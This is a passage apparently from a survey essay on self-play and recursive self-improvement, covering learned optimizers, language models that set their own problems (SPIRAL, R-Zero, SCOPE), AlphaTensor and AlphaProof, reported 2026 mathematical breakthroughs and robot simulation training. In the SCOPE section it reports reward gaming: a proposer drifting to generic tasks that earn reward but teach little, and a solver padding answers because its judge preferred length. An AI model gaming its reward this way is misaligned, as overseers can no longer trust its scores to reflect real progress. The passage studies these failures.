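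A stricter test would use the discovered rule, Disco103, to do the outer loop's job. Disco103 can't do this directly, because it trains agents that act and receive rewards, whereas the outer loop calculates changes to a network's weights. Someone would have to turn discovery into a game in which an agent proposes changes to a learning rule and is rewarded according to how well other agents then learn. Scoring a single move could take millions of steps of play. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment with DiscoRL.

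### Optimizers that train themselves

Researchers have closed a loop like this for a different part of the learning process, the optimizer, which turns a network's errors into changes to its weights. Most developers use a hand-written optimizer called Adam, and the agents in Gaspard's experiments used it even when their targets came from a discovered rule. An optimizer can also be a neural network, and because training that network means adjusting its weights, one learned optimizer can train another.

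In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020), Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained an optimizer on about 6,000 small machine-learning tasks, none of which resembled training an optimizer. They then used it to train new optimizers from scratch. It did about as well as Adam for 10,000 steps, the length of the runs it had been trained on, but results got worse when training continued beyond that.

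The following year, *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (Metz, Freeman et al., 2021) removed Adam altogether. The experiment began with ten random optimizers that trained one another. About every three hours, the program compared two of the ten on 100 tasks and kept the better one, along with the optimizer that was training it. Progress was very slow at first, then sped up as the optimizers got better at improving optimizers. After ten days on 500,000 processor cores, the best ones beat Adam on the training tasks, even when Adam's step size was tuned separately for each task.

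This is a narrow form of recursive self-improvement, and it sped up over time, unlike AlphaZero-style training on Hex. People still supplied the tasks, designed the optimizer network and decided how to choose winners. The gains must also run out eventually, because a network of fixed size can only get so good at a fixed set of tasks. Ten days was long enough to observe the acceleration, but it gives little idea of where the process would stop.

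A larger project, described in *VeLO* (2022), went back to using Adam to update the learned optimizer. Training took a month on up to about 4,000 chips, and the tasks included training other learned optimizers. Engineers watched the run and intervened when it went wrong. They changed the mix of tasks, returned to an earlier saved version when results got worse, and lengthened the practice runs from 20,000 steps to 200,000 after finding that the optimizer did badly on long ones.

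## Language models trained by self-play

AlphaZero and the XLand agents began with random weights, and their skills stayed within games. A language model can already write English, do arithmetic and explain a plan before self-play begins, so practice at a game might also improve its reasoning outside the game. Researchers have tried this with simple games, and have also had models write their own problems and then practise solving them. Either method would ease a shortage of training problems, because developers usually teach models to reason by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and people have to collect or write those problems.

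### SPIRAL: better mathematics from three small games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on noughts and crosses, a negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, a three-card game. One model plays both sides. On each turn it receives the state of the game and the side it is playing, writes out its reasoning, and then gives its move. The only reward comes at the end of the game and is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

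The two sides rarely have equal chances, since moving first is an advantage in noughts and crosses. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average b of the results for each game g and side p, and trains on the difference between the result R and that average:

A = R − b(g, p)

If the first player averages +0.4 and the second averages −0.4, a draw counts as −0.4 for the first player and +0.4 for the second. Without this adjustment, the model gradually stopped writing any reasoning before its moves, and its scores on reasoning tests fell.

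The main experiment used Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model (one trained mostly to predict human text) with 4 billion parameters. The researchers tested it on eight sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, none of which appear in the games:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| Imitating 25,000 records of a larger model's play | 39.7 |
| Self-play on Kuhn poker only | 43.4 |
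| Self-play on all three games | 44.5 |

Liu and colleagues think that the model applies habits of reasoning from the games to mathematics. For example, a poker player holding the lowest card can compare folding, which loses one chip, with calling, which loses two. Splitting an equation into cases uses the same habit. According to an analysis by another language model, case-by-case reasoning appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions late in training. Calculations of expected value appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. These habits became more common as the scores rose, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

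In the table, training on Kuhn poker alone produced 9.4 of the 10.5 points. There is very little to learn from a game with three cards, so practice probably got the model to use abilities it already had rather than teaching it new ones. The gains were also much smaller for models with more training: 2.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already followed instructions, and 1.4 for a DeepSeek model already trained in reasoning. A base model has had little practice at answering questions step by step, so many kinds of training might help it.

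### Would any reward have worked?

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues reported that some Qwen models got better at mathematics even when their rewards carried no information about which answers were right. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's existing habits more frequent, and some of Qwen's habits help with mathematics. SPIRAL's largest gains were on Qwen models, so its games might also have reinforced these habits.

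Some of SPIRAL's own experiments count against this. A model that practised against an opponent making random moves did not improve on the reasoning tests. One that practised against a fixed Gemini model raised its win rate from 0 to 62.5%, but gained less on the tests than one that played itself. Self-play also added 8.0 points to Octothinker-8B-Base, a Llama-family model. However, sensible play still wins more often against a random opponent, so the reward in that experiment was not random. A more direct test would keep self-play but decide the winners by tossing a coin.

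*STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reran SPIRAL's published code and got mixed results. On AMC-23, a set of 40 competition problems, the trained model scored 45% against the base model's 50%, whereas SPIRAL had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. The drop amounts to two problems, and the same trained model gained 18 points on another mathematics test. The transfer looks real, but a single benchmark is a poor guide to its size.

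Feng and colleagues also object that a reward for winning cannot distinguish a general method from a rule that works in only one game, such as "King beats Queen". They had GPT-4 grade the reasoning in each game and gave more weight to games with general reasoning. This raised the AMC-23 score to 60%, but the improvement now depended partly on a stronger model's judgement.

### GameSmith: more games, and a teacher

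If three games help, more might help further. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write 26 new games, which together with SPIRAL's three made 29 game families and 336 variants. A model can easily write a game that runs but doesn't follow its own rules, so the system includes several safeguards. One model describes the game and another writes the code for legal moves and winning, while the code that assigns rewards stays fixed. A model from a different model family then writes its own version from the same description. The system runs the same playthroughs in both versions and rejects the game if the results ever differ.

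During training, the student first imitates a teacher, Qwen3-32B, playing these games against itself, including the reasoning the teacher writes before each move. The student then plays against itself. Qwen3-4B-Base's score on 13 tests rose from 45.5 to 62.5 after imitation and to 64.9 after self-play, so imitation accounted for 17.0 of the 19.4 points gained. Self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points across the four models tested.

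Li and colleagues also gave the students the same amount of teacher data from other sources:

| What the student imitated | Qwen3-4B-Base | Mistral-Nemo |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.5 | 43.1 |
| GameSmith moves, without the reasoning | 28.8 | 8.4 |
| SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 | 42.7 |
| Problems that aren't games | 60.8 | 53.7 |
| GameSmith games | 62.5 | 47.9 |

Without the teacher's written reasoning, both students ended up far worse than they began. The subject of that reasoning mattered less. Ordinary logic and mathematics problems helped Qwen3-4B-Base almost as much as games did, and they helped Mistral-Nemo much more than games did.

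Games are practical for training because code can determine who won. The ordinary problems, by contrast, came from eight datasets that already included answers, and the researchers kept only the teacher's correct solutions. With the amount of play held constant, increasing the number of game families from four to 23 raised the student's average score from 59.1 to 63.5. With all 29 families, however, the average stopped rising after about 1,000 recorded sequences of play. AlphaZero kept getting stronger over millions of games, but a student learning only reasoning habits appears to pick up most of them quickly.

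### Models that set their own problems

SPIRAL's games limit what a model can practise, but a model can avoid this limit by writing its own problems. The position paper *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* divides this kind of training into three roles: a proposer writes tasks, a solver attempts them, and a verifier provides the training signal. One model can fill more than one role.

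In Absolute Zero, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, one model acts as both proposer and solver, and the verifier is a program that runs Python code. The proposer might write a function that doubles a number and adds one, and choose the input 5. Running the code gives 11, which the solver has to predict. In other tasks, the solver works out a missing input or writes the function from example inputs and outputs.

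The proposer has to aim at the right difficulty. The solver attempts each problem several times, and training favours the attempts that scored above the group's average. If every attempt succeeds, or every attempt fails, none stands out and the solver learns nothing. One common reward for the proposer depends on the solve rate s, the share of attempts that succeed:

r = 1 − 2|s − ½|

- If the solver always fails, s = 0 and r = 1 − 2 × ½ = 0.
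- If it succeeds half the time, s = ½ and r = 1.
- If it always succeeds, s = 1 and r = 0 again.

As the solver improves, familiar problems become too easy to earn the proposer any reward, so the proposer has to produce harder ones. XLand's filter on training tasks served the same purpose, but it could only choose among tasks from a fixed generator.

The exact reward formula may matter little. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) replaced Absolute Zero's original reward, which favours harder problems, with this formula. Final accuracy fell by 2%.

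R-Zero, by Huang and colleagues (2025), separately trains two copies of a model, a proposer that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers them. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer counts as correct, with no program to check it. *R-Diverse*, by Li, He and colleagues (2026), gives the proposer's reward as min(s, 1 − s), less a penalty for repetition, where s is now the share of attempts that give the most common answer. With ten attempts, the reward before the penalty is 0 if all agree, 0.5 if five agree, and 0.1 if all differ, since s can't go below 0.1.

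Agreement among attempts is a much weaker check than running code. If six out of ten attempts give the same wrong answer, R-Zero treats that answer as correct and trains the solver to repeat it.

Both methods work on base models. The R-Diverse paper reports that Qwen3-4B-Base averages 42.6 on seven mathematics tests, rising to 46.4 with Absolute Zero and 49.1 with R-Zero. But *OpenSIR* (Kwan, Leang and colleagues, 2025) found much less benefit for models with further training. Neither method added more than 1.6 points in mathematics on two models already trained to follow instructions. On two models already trained in reasoning, scores fell in three of the four combinations of model and method. This pattern, also seen in SPIRAL, is discouraging for continued self-improvement, which would require a method to keep working on models that are already good.

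### Why the gains fade

Even on a base model, R-Zero's improvement didn't last. Its mathematics average peaked at 49.1 after three rounds and fell to 42.9 by the fifth, close to where it started. The R-Diverse team traced the decline to repetitive questions. They used GPT-4o to check whether each new question was equivalent to one from an earlier round, and found that the share of repeats rose from 71% to 84%.

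R-Zero's penalty for repetition failed to prevent this for two reasons. It compared questions only with others in the same batch, so the proposer could repeat the same questions in the next round. It also compared questions by their wording, and a puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits is worded quite differently from one about cars and wheels, even though both take the same steps to solve.

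R-Diverse keeps a record of questions from all previous rounds and penalises new ones that are too similar to them. To compare methods of solution instead of wording, another model translates each question into a short Python program, with names like "chickens" replaced by symbols, and the system measures how similar the programs are. Old questions also make up 30% of the solver's practice, to reduce forgetting. After five rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base had these averages:

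| Version | Mathematics average |
|---|---|
| R-Zero | 42.9 |
| R-Diverse | 52.6 |
| R-Diverse without the record of earlier questions | 49.6 |
| R-Diverse without the comparison of solution methods | 50.5 |
| R-Diverse without practice on old questions | 51.2 |

The record of earlier questions serves much the same purpose as the past opponents in fictitious self-play, which keep a learner from cycling through the same strategies.

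R-Diverse only partly fixes the repetition, since GPT-4o still judged 53% of its final questions to be repeats. The questions became only slightly harder. The original model could solve 47.5% of those from the first round and 39% of those from the fifth. Five rounds of steady progress are also too few to tell whether it would continue for fifty.

Other researchers have tried related repairs. OCNR trains a detector on the problems a solver has already practised, using the solver's internal representation of them, and penalises the proposer for writing problems the detector recognises. This reduced the decline in both mathematics and coding. OpenSIR rewards new problems for differing widely in meaning from every earlier one and for needing long solutions. Starting from the single question "What is 1+1?", it raised mathematics scores by 2.4 to 4.0 points in the four models that had gained little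 from Absolute Zero and R-Zero. Because OpenSIR decides the right answer by majority vote, the main obstacle here seems to have been a lack of new problems more than a lack of reliable checking.

### Bringing in outside information

Penalties for repetition push the proposer away from old problems, but they don't give it new knowledge to write about. The position paper argues that a self-improving loop plateaus when it produces more data without adding information that the solver can learn. One remedy it proposes is to bring in outside material.

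Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, many of whom also worked on SPIRAL, tried this on a model with 30 billion parameters. The proposer reads mathematics and science documents and writes complete games as Python programs, each with a hint. The solver plays some rounds with the hint and some without, and the proposer's reward depends partly on the difference:

regret = average score with the hint − average score without it

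In one generated task, the solver averaged 0.65 with the hint and 0.30 without it, a difference of 0.35. If a task is impossible, the hint doesn't help, and if the solver has already mastered it, the hint isn't needed. In both cases the proposer gets no reward from this term. A simple solve rate can't distinguish an impossible problem from one that is too hard for now.

The documents made the games much more diverse. On a scale where 1 means every game is different, the games scored 0.68 with the documents and 0.04 without them. The model's average score on eight tests rose from 50.2 to 58.3, compared with 53.0 for the best fixed set of practice environments. Most of the gain was on automatically generated puzzles, which resemble the training games. Scores in competition mathematics rose by only about one point.

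SPADE's proposer learns to design practice for itself, but the variety in that practice comes largely from documents that people wrote, so SPADE is not a closed system in Schaul's terms.

### Working without an outside verifier

Many useful tasks have no single right answer, so neither a Python program nor a majority vote can check them. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) used self-play for such tasks, including writing a plan and answering a research question at length. The proposer reads a Wikipedia article and writes a task based on it. A frozen copy of the original model then reads the article, writes a checklist for a good answer, and grades the solver's answer against it. An answer that meets three of five criteria scores 0.6. The solver has to search for the information without seeing the article, so the grading model has information that the solver lacks.

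Over three rounds of self-play, Qwen2.5-7B's average score on eight open-ended tests rose from 24.4 to 30.9, then 33.0, then 34.8. Training on about 9,000 human-selected prompts gave 33.4. A different, newer model graded these tests, so the solver had not simply learned to score well with its own judge. However, part of the large first gain came from learning to use the search tool, and the later rounds added only about two points each.

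The system needed several protections against false success. On Qwen3-8B, which started at 37.7, Kwan and colleagues removed them one at a time:

| Version | Score after three rounds |
|---|---|
| Full system | 43.1 |
| Proposer frozen after the first round | 40.5 |
| No check that tasks relate to their article | 37.4 |
| No penalty for very long answers | 32.8 |

Without the check on tasks, the proposer drifted towards generic tasks that earned it a good reward but taught the solver little. When the length penalty was removed, the solver wrote increasingly long answers because the judge preferred them. Both versions performed about as well as the full system for two rounds and fell below the original model only in the third. The problem would not have shown up in a shorter trial, which is a reason for caution about any self-improving system that has run for only a few rounds.

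Earlier, an agent in GameBoyWorlds that judged its own attempts became much worse at its games. SCOPE's judge may have succeeded because it worked from a document with specific facts. The quality of the checklists mattered more than the quality of the grading. When a smaller model wrote the checklists, it often left out the facts, and the average score fell by 2.8 points.

*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different situation, in which a model faces one hard programming problem and can't check its answers. The proposer writes related problems, with a reference program for each, and the solver practises on them. If the hard problem involves finding the largest common divisor of certain groups of numbers, for instance, a practice problem might ask for the largest integer that divides at least K numbers in a list. Running the reference program for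 a practice problem gives the right outputs, which can be used to check the solver's answers.

This raised the share of correct answers by 35 percentage points with no check on the target. It also did better than majority voting when the correct answer was only the second most common, so the practice taught the model something that counting its own answers could not. But the method helped only when the model could already solve the target at least occasionally, with almost no improvement on problems it originally solved less than 10% of the time.

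### Does self-play add new abilities?

That last result raises the question of whether this training teaches a model to solve new problems or only to solve familiar ones more reliably. Researchers often use pass@k to investigate this. It is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

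1 − (1 − p)^k

If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves one 20% of the time and the other 1% of the time. After training, it solves the easier one 90% of the time and never solves the harder one. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 10.5%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model averages about 96% and the trained model only 50%. In this example, training makes the model more reliable but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

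Chae and colleagues found a milder version of this with Absolute Zero. They compared trained and original versions of two Qwen coding models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, on programming and competition mathematics. The trained versions were ahead when k was small, and the base models were ahead when k was large. The difference at large k was not statistically significant, so training may not have cost the models anything. But there was no sign that it had extended their range either. (Pass@k is also imperfect in competition mathematics, where a model with hundreds of attempts may guess a whole-number answer by luck.)

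They explain the result with an argument from *The Invisible Leash* (2025) by Wu and colleagues. Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely only if the model samples it and it earns a reward. A model never samples an answer to which it gives zero probability, so that probability stays at zero. This restriction still applies to every answer when the model chooses its own problems.

Language models give almost every possible answer some tiny probability, so the argument has little force if taken literally. In practice, though, an answer may be too rare to turn up in any feasible number of attempts. That limit can move, because practice on easier problems changes the same weights that the model uses on harder ones, and might make a one-in-a-billion answer common enough to find. AlphaGo Zero's untrained network had essentially no chance of playing a whole game at professional level, but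 it got there through many small improvements, each within reach of its search. The limit therefore applies more clearly to a single step of learning than to a long series of them.

Experiments conflict on whether language models can take such a path. Test-Time Self-Play was designed to build a path from easier problems to a hard one, and it failed when the hard one was nearly out of reach. *ProRL* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, reports success with much longer reinforcement learning on a wide variety of tasks. The trained model stayed ahead of its base model when both were allowed many attempts per problem, and it solved some problems that the base model never solved in any number of attempts. This is evidence against the idea that the base model's abilities generally limit what reinforcement learning can achieve. But the tasks came from existing collections, so it is not evidence that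 models can exceed that limit with problems they set themselves.

Even where self-play limits a model to what it can already produce, that may include things people don't yet know. A model's samples could include a rare correct proof that is new to every mathematician, but finding it would require a way to tell it from the incorrect ones.

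## Mathematics treated as a game

A computer can reliably check a proof written in a formal language, in which each step must follow from earlier steps by fixed rules. This check plays much the same role as the rules that determine who has won a game of Go. Mathematics also always has harder theorems to prove, whereas a perfect Go player would have nothing left to learn. Several of the people behind AlphaGo Zero and MuZero applied their method to mathematics, starting with a problem they could turn almost literally into a game.

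### AlphaTensor: multiplying matrices in fewer steps

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, introduced AlphaTensor, a program that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying matrices takes up much of the computing in neural networks and scientific software. Number the entries of two 2×2 matrices a₁ to a₄ and b₁ to b₄, from left to right and top to bottom. The entries of their product are

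c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₃

c₂ = a₁b₂ + a₂b₄

c₃ = a₃b₁ + a₄b₃

c₄ = a₃b₂ + a₄b₄

Multiplying two 2×2 matrices the standard way takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, though it requires more additions. Saving one multiplication matters for large matrices, because each entry can itself be a smaller matrix, and multiplying matrices takes far more computation than adding them.

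AlphaTensor treats the search for such methods as a game for one player:

- **State.** The board is a three-dimensional table T. At the start, T(i, j, k) is 1 if the product aᵢbⱼ appears in cₖ, and 0 if it doesn't. For 2×2 matrices the table has 64 entries, and eight of them are 1.
- **Move.** The player picks three lists of numbers, u, v and w, and subtracts uᵢvⱼwₖ from every entry T(i, j, k). Each move stands for one multiplication. The list u sets which a's to add together, v does the same for the b's, and w sets which entries of the product receive the result.
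- **Reward.** Each move costs one point, and the game ends when every entry is 0. The best score therefore belongs to the method with the fewest multiplications.

The textbook method removes one of the eight 1s at a time. One of Strassen's seven multiplications is (a₁ + a₄)(b₁ + b₄), which contributes to c₁ and c₄, so as a move it is u = v = w = (1, 0, 0, 1). If played first, it removes two of the 1s but turns six zeros into −1, leaving 12 non-zero entries instead of eight. A player who only tried to clear as many entries as possible with each move would never choose it, yet Strassen's other six multiplications then finish the game. Finding such moves requires looking ahead, as AlphaZero does in chess.

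AlphaTensor used whole numbers from −2 to 2 in its lists. For 4×4 matrices, each move consists of three lists of 16 entries, so there are 5⁴⁸ possible moves, or about 10³³. The network proposes a sample of them for the search to explore.

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's method and the best known method for 3×3 matrices, which needs 23 multiplications. A 4×4 matrix is also a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47, but only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. Combining its solutions for small matrices also improved the best known counts for over 70 larger sizes. When the researchers changed the reward to the running time on a particular chip, AlphaTensor found methods suited to it.

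Of the mathematical systems discussed here, AlphaTensor is closest to AlphaGo Zero. According to Google DeepMind (2022), it started without knowledge of existing multiplication methods. People translated the problem into a table, designed a network for such tables, and supplied ways to exploit their symmetries. They also gave it worked examples, but a program could make these without human help by choosing random moves and adding up the tables they would cancel, which produces a puzzle with a known solution. Sun and Li (2024) used the same method when they reproduced the system in *OpenTensor*. Few problems can be generated so easily from their answers. *Fast Matrix Multiplication Without Tears* (2023) adds that training took a week on 64 TPUs and needed a rather complex network and several training phases.

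### AlphaProof: proof steps as moves

AlphaTensor can play only one game. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, Nature, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which looks for proofs of any statement that can be written in Lean. Lean is a programming language for mathematics that includes a program to check every step.

Suppose the task is to prove that the square of an even number n is even. In simplified form, the game might go like this:

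| Move | What remains to prove |
|---|---|
| (start) | n² is even |
| Write n as 2k | (2k)² is even |
| Offer 2k² as half of it | (2k)² = 2 × 2k² |
| Have Lean do the algebra | Nothing |

AlphaProof treats proving a theorem as a game. The state is what the player knows and what remains to prove. A move is a line of code in Lean, which rejects invalid moves. Some moves split the goal into several, all of which the player must then prove. Like AlphaZero, AlphaProof uses a network to suggest moves and evaluate positions, and a tree search to explore them.

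A prover has no improving opponent to practise against, so it needs a large stock of problems of varying difficulty, and few existed in Lean. Hubert and colleagues therefore used a version of the Gemini language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical English into about 80 million Lean statements. A single attempt at translation succeeded about 60% of the time, but AlphaProof can still practise on a mistranslated problem by proving or disproving it. For example, leaving out the word "positive" produces a different statement, which may be false but can still be used for practice.

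For the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept training after seeing the problem. It generated many variants, such as special cases and simpler versions, and practised on them before returning to the original. Small-scale self-play on programming problems later used a similar idea, but it had no equivalent of Lean to check answers to the original problem.

DeepMind tested the system on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and a separate geometry program solved a fourth. The combined score was equivalent to a silver medal, according to Nature Asia. Google DeepMind (2024) explained that people translated the problems into Lean by hand and that some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

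AlphaProof relied much more on human mathematics than AlphaTensor did. People wrote its million practice problems, the formal proofs it first learned from (about 100,000, by Silver and Sutton's count), and the library of Lean definitions and theorems it could use in its proofs. It also did not surpass human results, since some students solved more of the Olympiad.

### The results of 2026

Language models soon took over most of this work. In AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, a language model rewrites programs and keeps those that score well. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. The system slightly improved the best known answer on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes an agent more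 like AlphaProof, in which a language model proposes strategies and Lean checks each step. That agent solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

The most famous results of the year came from much more general models. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, asks whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. In September OpenAI's system proved that they can. It showed that when a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, the fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes about 10,000 agents that worked at once and could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that the equations never break down and others to disprove it.

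OpenAI's researchers also steered the effort. When nearly 100 agents settled a similar question about fluids without viscosity, OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution to build on. It also passed the most useful ideas from each group to the others. The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started.

A month later OpenAI released a set of results, on 372 open problems, which had taken far less effort. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. Each result took about three hours of computing on average and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. A single agent with a single prompt produced almost all of the results, according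 to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

The 1859 Riemann hypothesis puts a tight limit on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of it that he had found with Claude, the company's model, written in 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians had confirmed every step with several proof-checkers by 21 November. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* contrasts this work with OpenAI's October results because Alpöge's expertise guided Claude through repeated attempts.

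djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, reports that dozens of open problems fell within a few months, some to AI systems alone and others to people with a great deal of AI help. djbinder knows of no precedent in the history of science, and suggests that the closest comparison may be what professional Go players went through after AlphaGo.

### How did developers train these systems?

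The published methods for AlphaTensor and AlphaProof show that both learned by playing a game with an exact result. Much less is public about the models behind the results of late 2026. OpenAI reports that it had been training its Navier–Stokes model since 28 August and that it switched the agents to a newer version partway through. It did not say in that account what tasks the model practised on or how it was rewarded. Alpöge's description of how he guided Claude towards the Riemann proof does not cover how Anthropic trained the model.

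It is reasonable to infer that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers contributed a great deal, since developers usually teach models to reason that way. It's less clear that these models learned to play the Lean game as AlphaProof did. The Navier–Stokes agents found their proof first, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean. Lean confirmed the finished result there but didn't check each step of the search. Lean may also have provided rewards during training, but OpenAI's account doesn't settle whether it did.

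An earlier OpenAI result further weakens the link to game-playing. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* covers a disproof of a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI said the disproof came from a general-purpose reasoning model that it had neither trained specifically for mathematics nor built to search through proof strategies. Evidence that these models are general makes it harder to attribute their success to practice on proofs.

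We can't be sure what human work went into training, either. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent almost a year on problems related to Navier–Stokes, partly using OpenAI's coding tool. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, describes the dispute that followed. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work, and that the proofs differ significantly. But it says anonymised data from the pair's sessions may have helped to improve its models, though it considers this unlikely.

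### Human mathematics inside the proofs

The proofs are better evidence of where the ideas came from. Roman Sauer, a mathematician who wrote in to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has an unusual technique of his own that replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. He found this technique, along with two papers that used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two completely different problems. Sauer called the solutions deeply creative and said he was stunned.

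The work on the Riemann hypothesis also built on existing mathematics. In an earlier attempt, Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but raised the proven lower bound on the share of relevant zeros that obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic says this drew on decades of research by mathematicians. One of OpenAI's October papers proved a weaker version of the hypothesis, and Leech and colleagues note that it describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio remarked that the full proof basically contains all the number theory of the last 50 years.

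Starting from human knowledge doesn't make the results less impressive, since every mathematician had access to the same literature, but it does make them a different kind of evidence from AlphaGo Zero. A mathematical AlphaGo Zero would start with only the rules of Lean, without a library of theorems, human problems or any text. It would have to come up with the idea of a prime number by itself. AlphaTensor did something like this in one small area, but the systems that solved famous problems started with most of what people already knew.

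These results do suggest that a system trained on human knowledge can go beyond it. If it has a way to check its work, it can combine known ideas into results that nobody had reached before.

Mathematics also lets results accumulate in a way that Go doesn't. As djbinder points out, a theorem stays proven, so each result can help prove others. OpenAI's proof about fluids without viscosity helped its agents with Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's October solution to a famous problem about equations with fractional solutions relies on two other new theorems from the same release. In each case, the new theorems made further progress easier without any change to how the model learned, so in the terms used earlier, x improved while φ stayed the same.

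### What a proof checker can't judge

Lean checks that a proof is valid for the statement entered, but not that this statement is the one intended. That hardly matters for training, as AlphaProof showed, but it matters a lot for a famous problem, so somebody has to compare the formal version with the original. This can be much easier than reading the proof. The weaker Riemann result takes up a 199-page paper, but its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition. Only 42% of the October results came with a complete formal proof. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

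Checking a proof also doesn't establish whether the theorem was worth proving. People chose the 4,000 problems, and the famous ones were famous because generations of mathematicians had found them fruitful. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI research to follow mathematics, but quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that there is little evidence so far of AI systems asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel adds that progress has leaned towards counterexamples, which are often easier to check than theories. The October results only weakly support that claim, because 79% of them were not counterexamples.

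The supply of good questions may become a constraint. A program could produce new statements endlessly, but most would be dull. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), compares using AI on open problems to mining a non-renewable resource. He also worries that mathematicians will stop sharing promising ideas if a rumour is enough to set thousands of AI agents to work on them. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that people should continue to decide which mathematics is worth doing. If they do, AI systems will depend on people for their goals even when they need no help with proofs.

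The Riemann proof also fits awkwardly with Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, which requires products to be learnable as well as novel. Alpöge's attempts to have Claude write the argument out for human readers came to over 250,000 pages, so he published only the Lean version, which nobody could learn much from directly. He expects other people to simplify the proof quickly, which would let mathematicians learn from it. But if future proofs grow faster than anyone can simplify them, a system could keep proving new theorems without being open-ended to any human observer.

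The mathematical results are weak evidence about fields without a verifier. An agent can submit a million faulty proofs to Lean, which will reject each one using very little compute. A historian's interpretation or a government's housing policy has no equivalent test, and a model trained to judge such things can be fooled, as the experiments with language models judging their own work showed. If OpenAI's model was as general as the company says, skills from other kinds of training probably helped it with mathematics. But solving Navier–Stokes doesn't test whether skill at proofs helps with work that no program can check.

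## Robots trained by self-play

Programs that play Go or prove theorems in Lean train under the same rules they are later tested on. A robot that practises in simulation faces different conditions in the real world, because no simulator exactly reproduces friction, worn gears or moving air. Training robots this way therefore tests whether self-taught skills still work when the simulation only approximates the real world.

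### Practising in an approximate world

Even a small error in the simulator can ruin a policy. A racing drone flying at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres a second, so it travels about 1.1 metres during a 40-millisecond delay between sensing and response. A policy trained in a simulator that omits this delay would start every turn about a metre late.

Training also favours whatever earns the most reward in the simulator, including movements that work only because the simulated physics is wrong.

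One remedy is to vary the physics. Let ξ stand for settings such as friction, weight and delay, and J(π, ξ) for the reward that policy π earns under them. Training then looks for the policy with the highest average:

maximise E[J(π, ξ)], with new values of ξ in each practice game

A policy that works across the whole range has a good chance of working on the real robot, but too much variation can make it overcautious.

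The other remedy is to measure the simulator's errors and add a correction:

real motion ≈ simulated motion + correction(state, action)

### Drone racing

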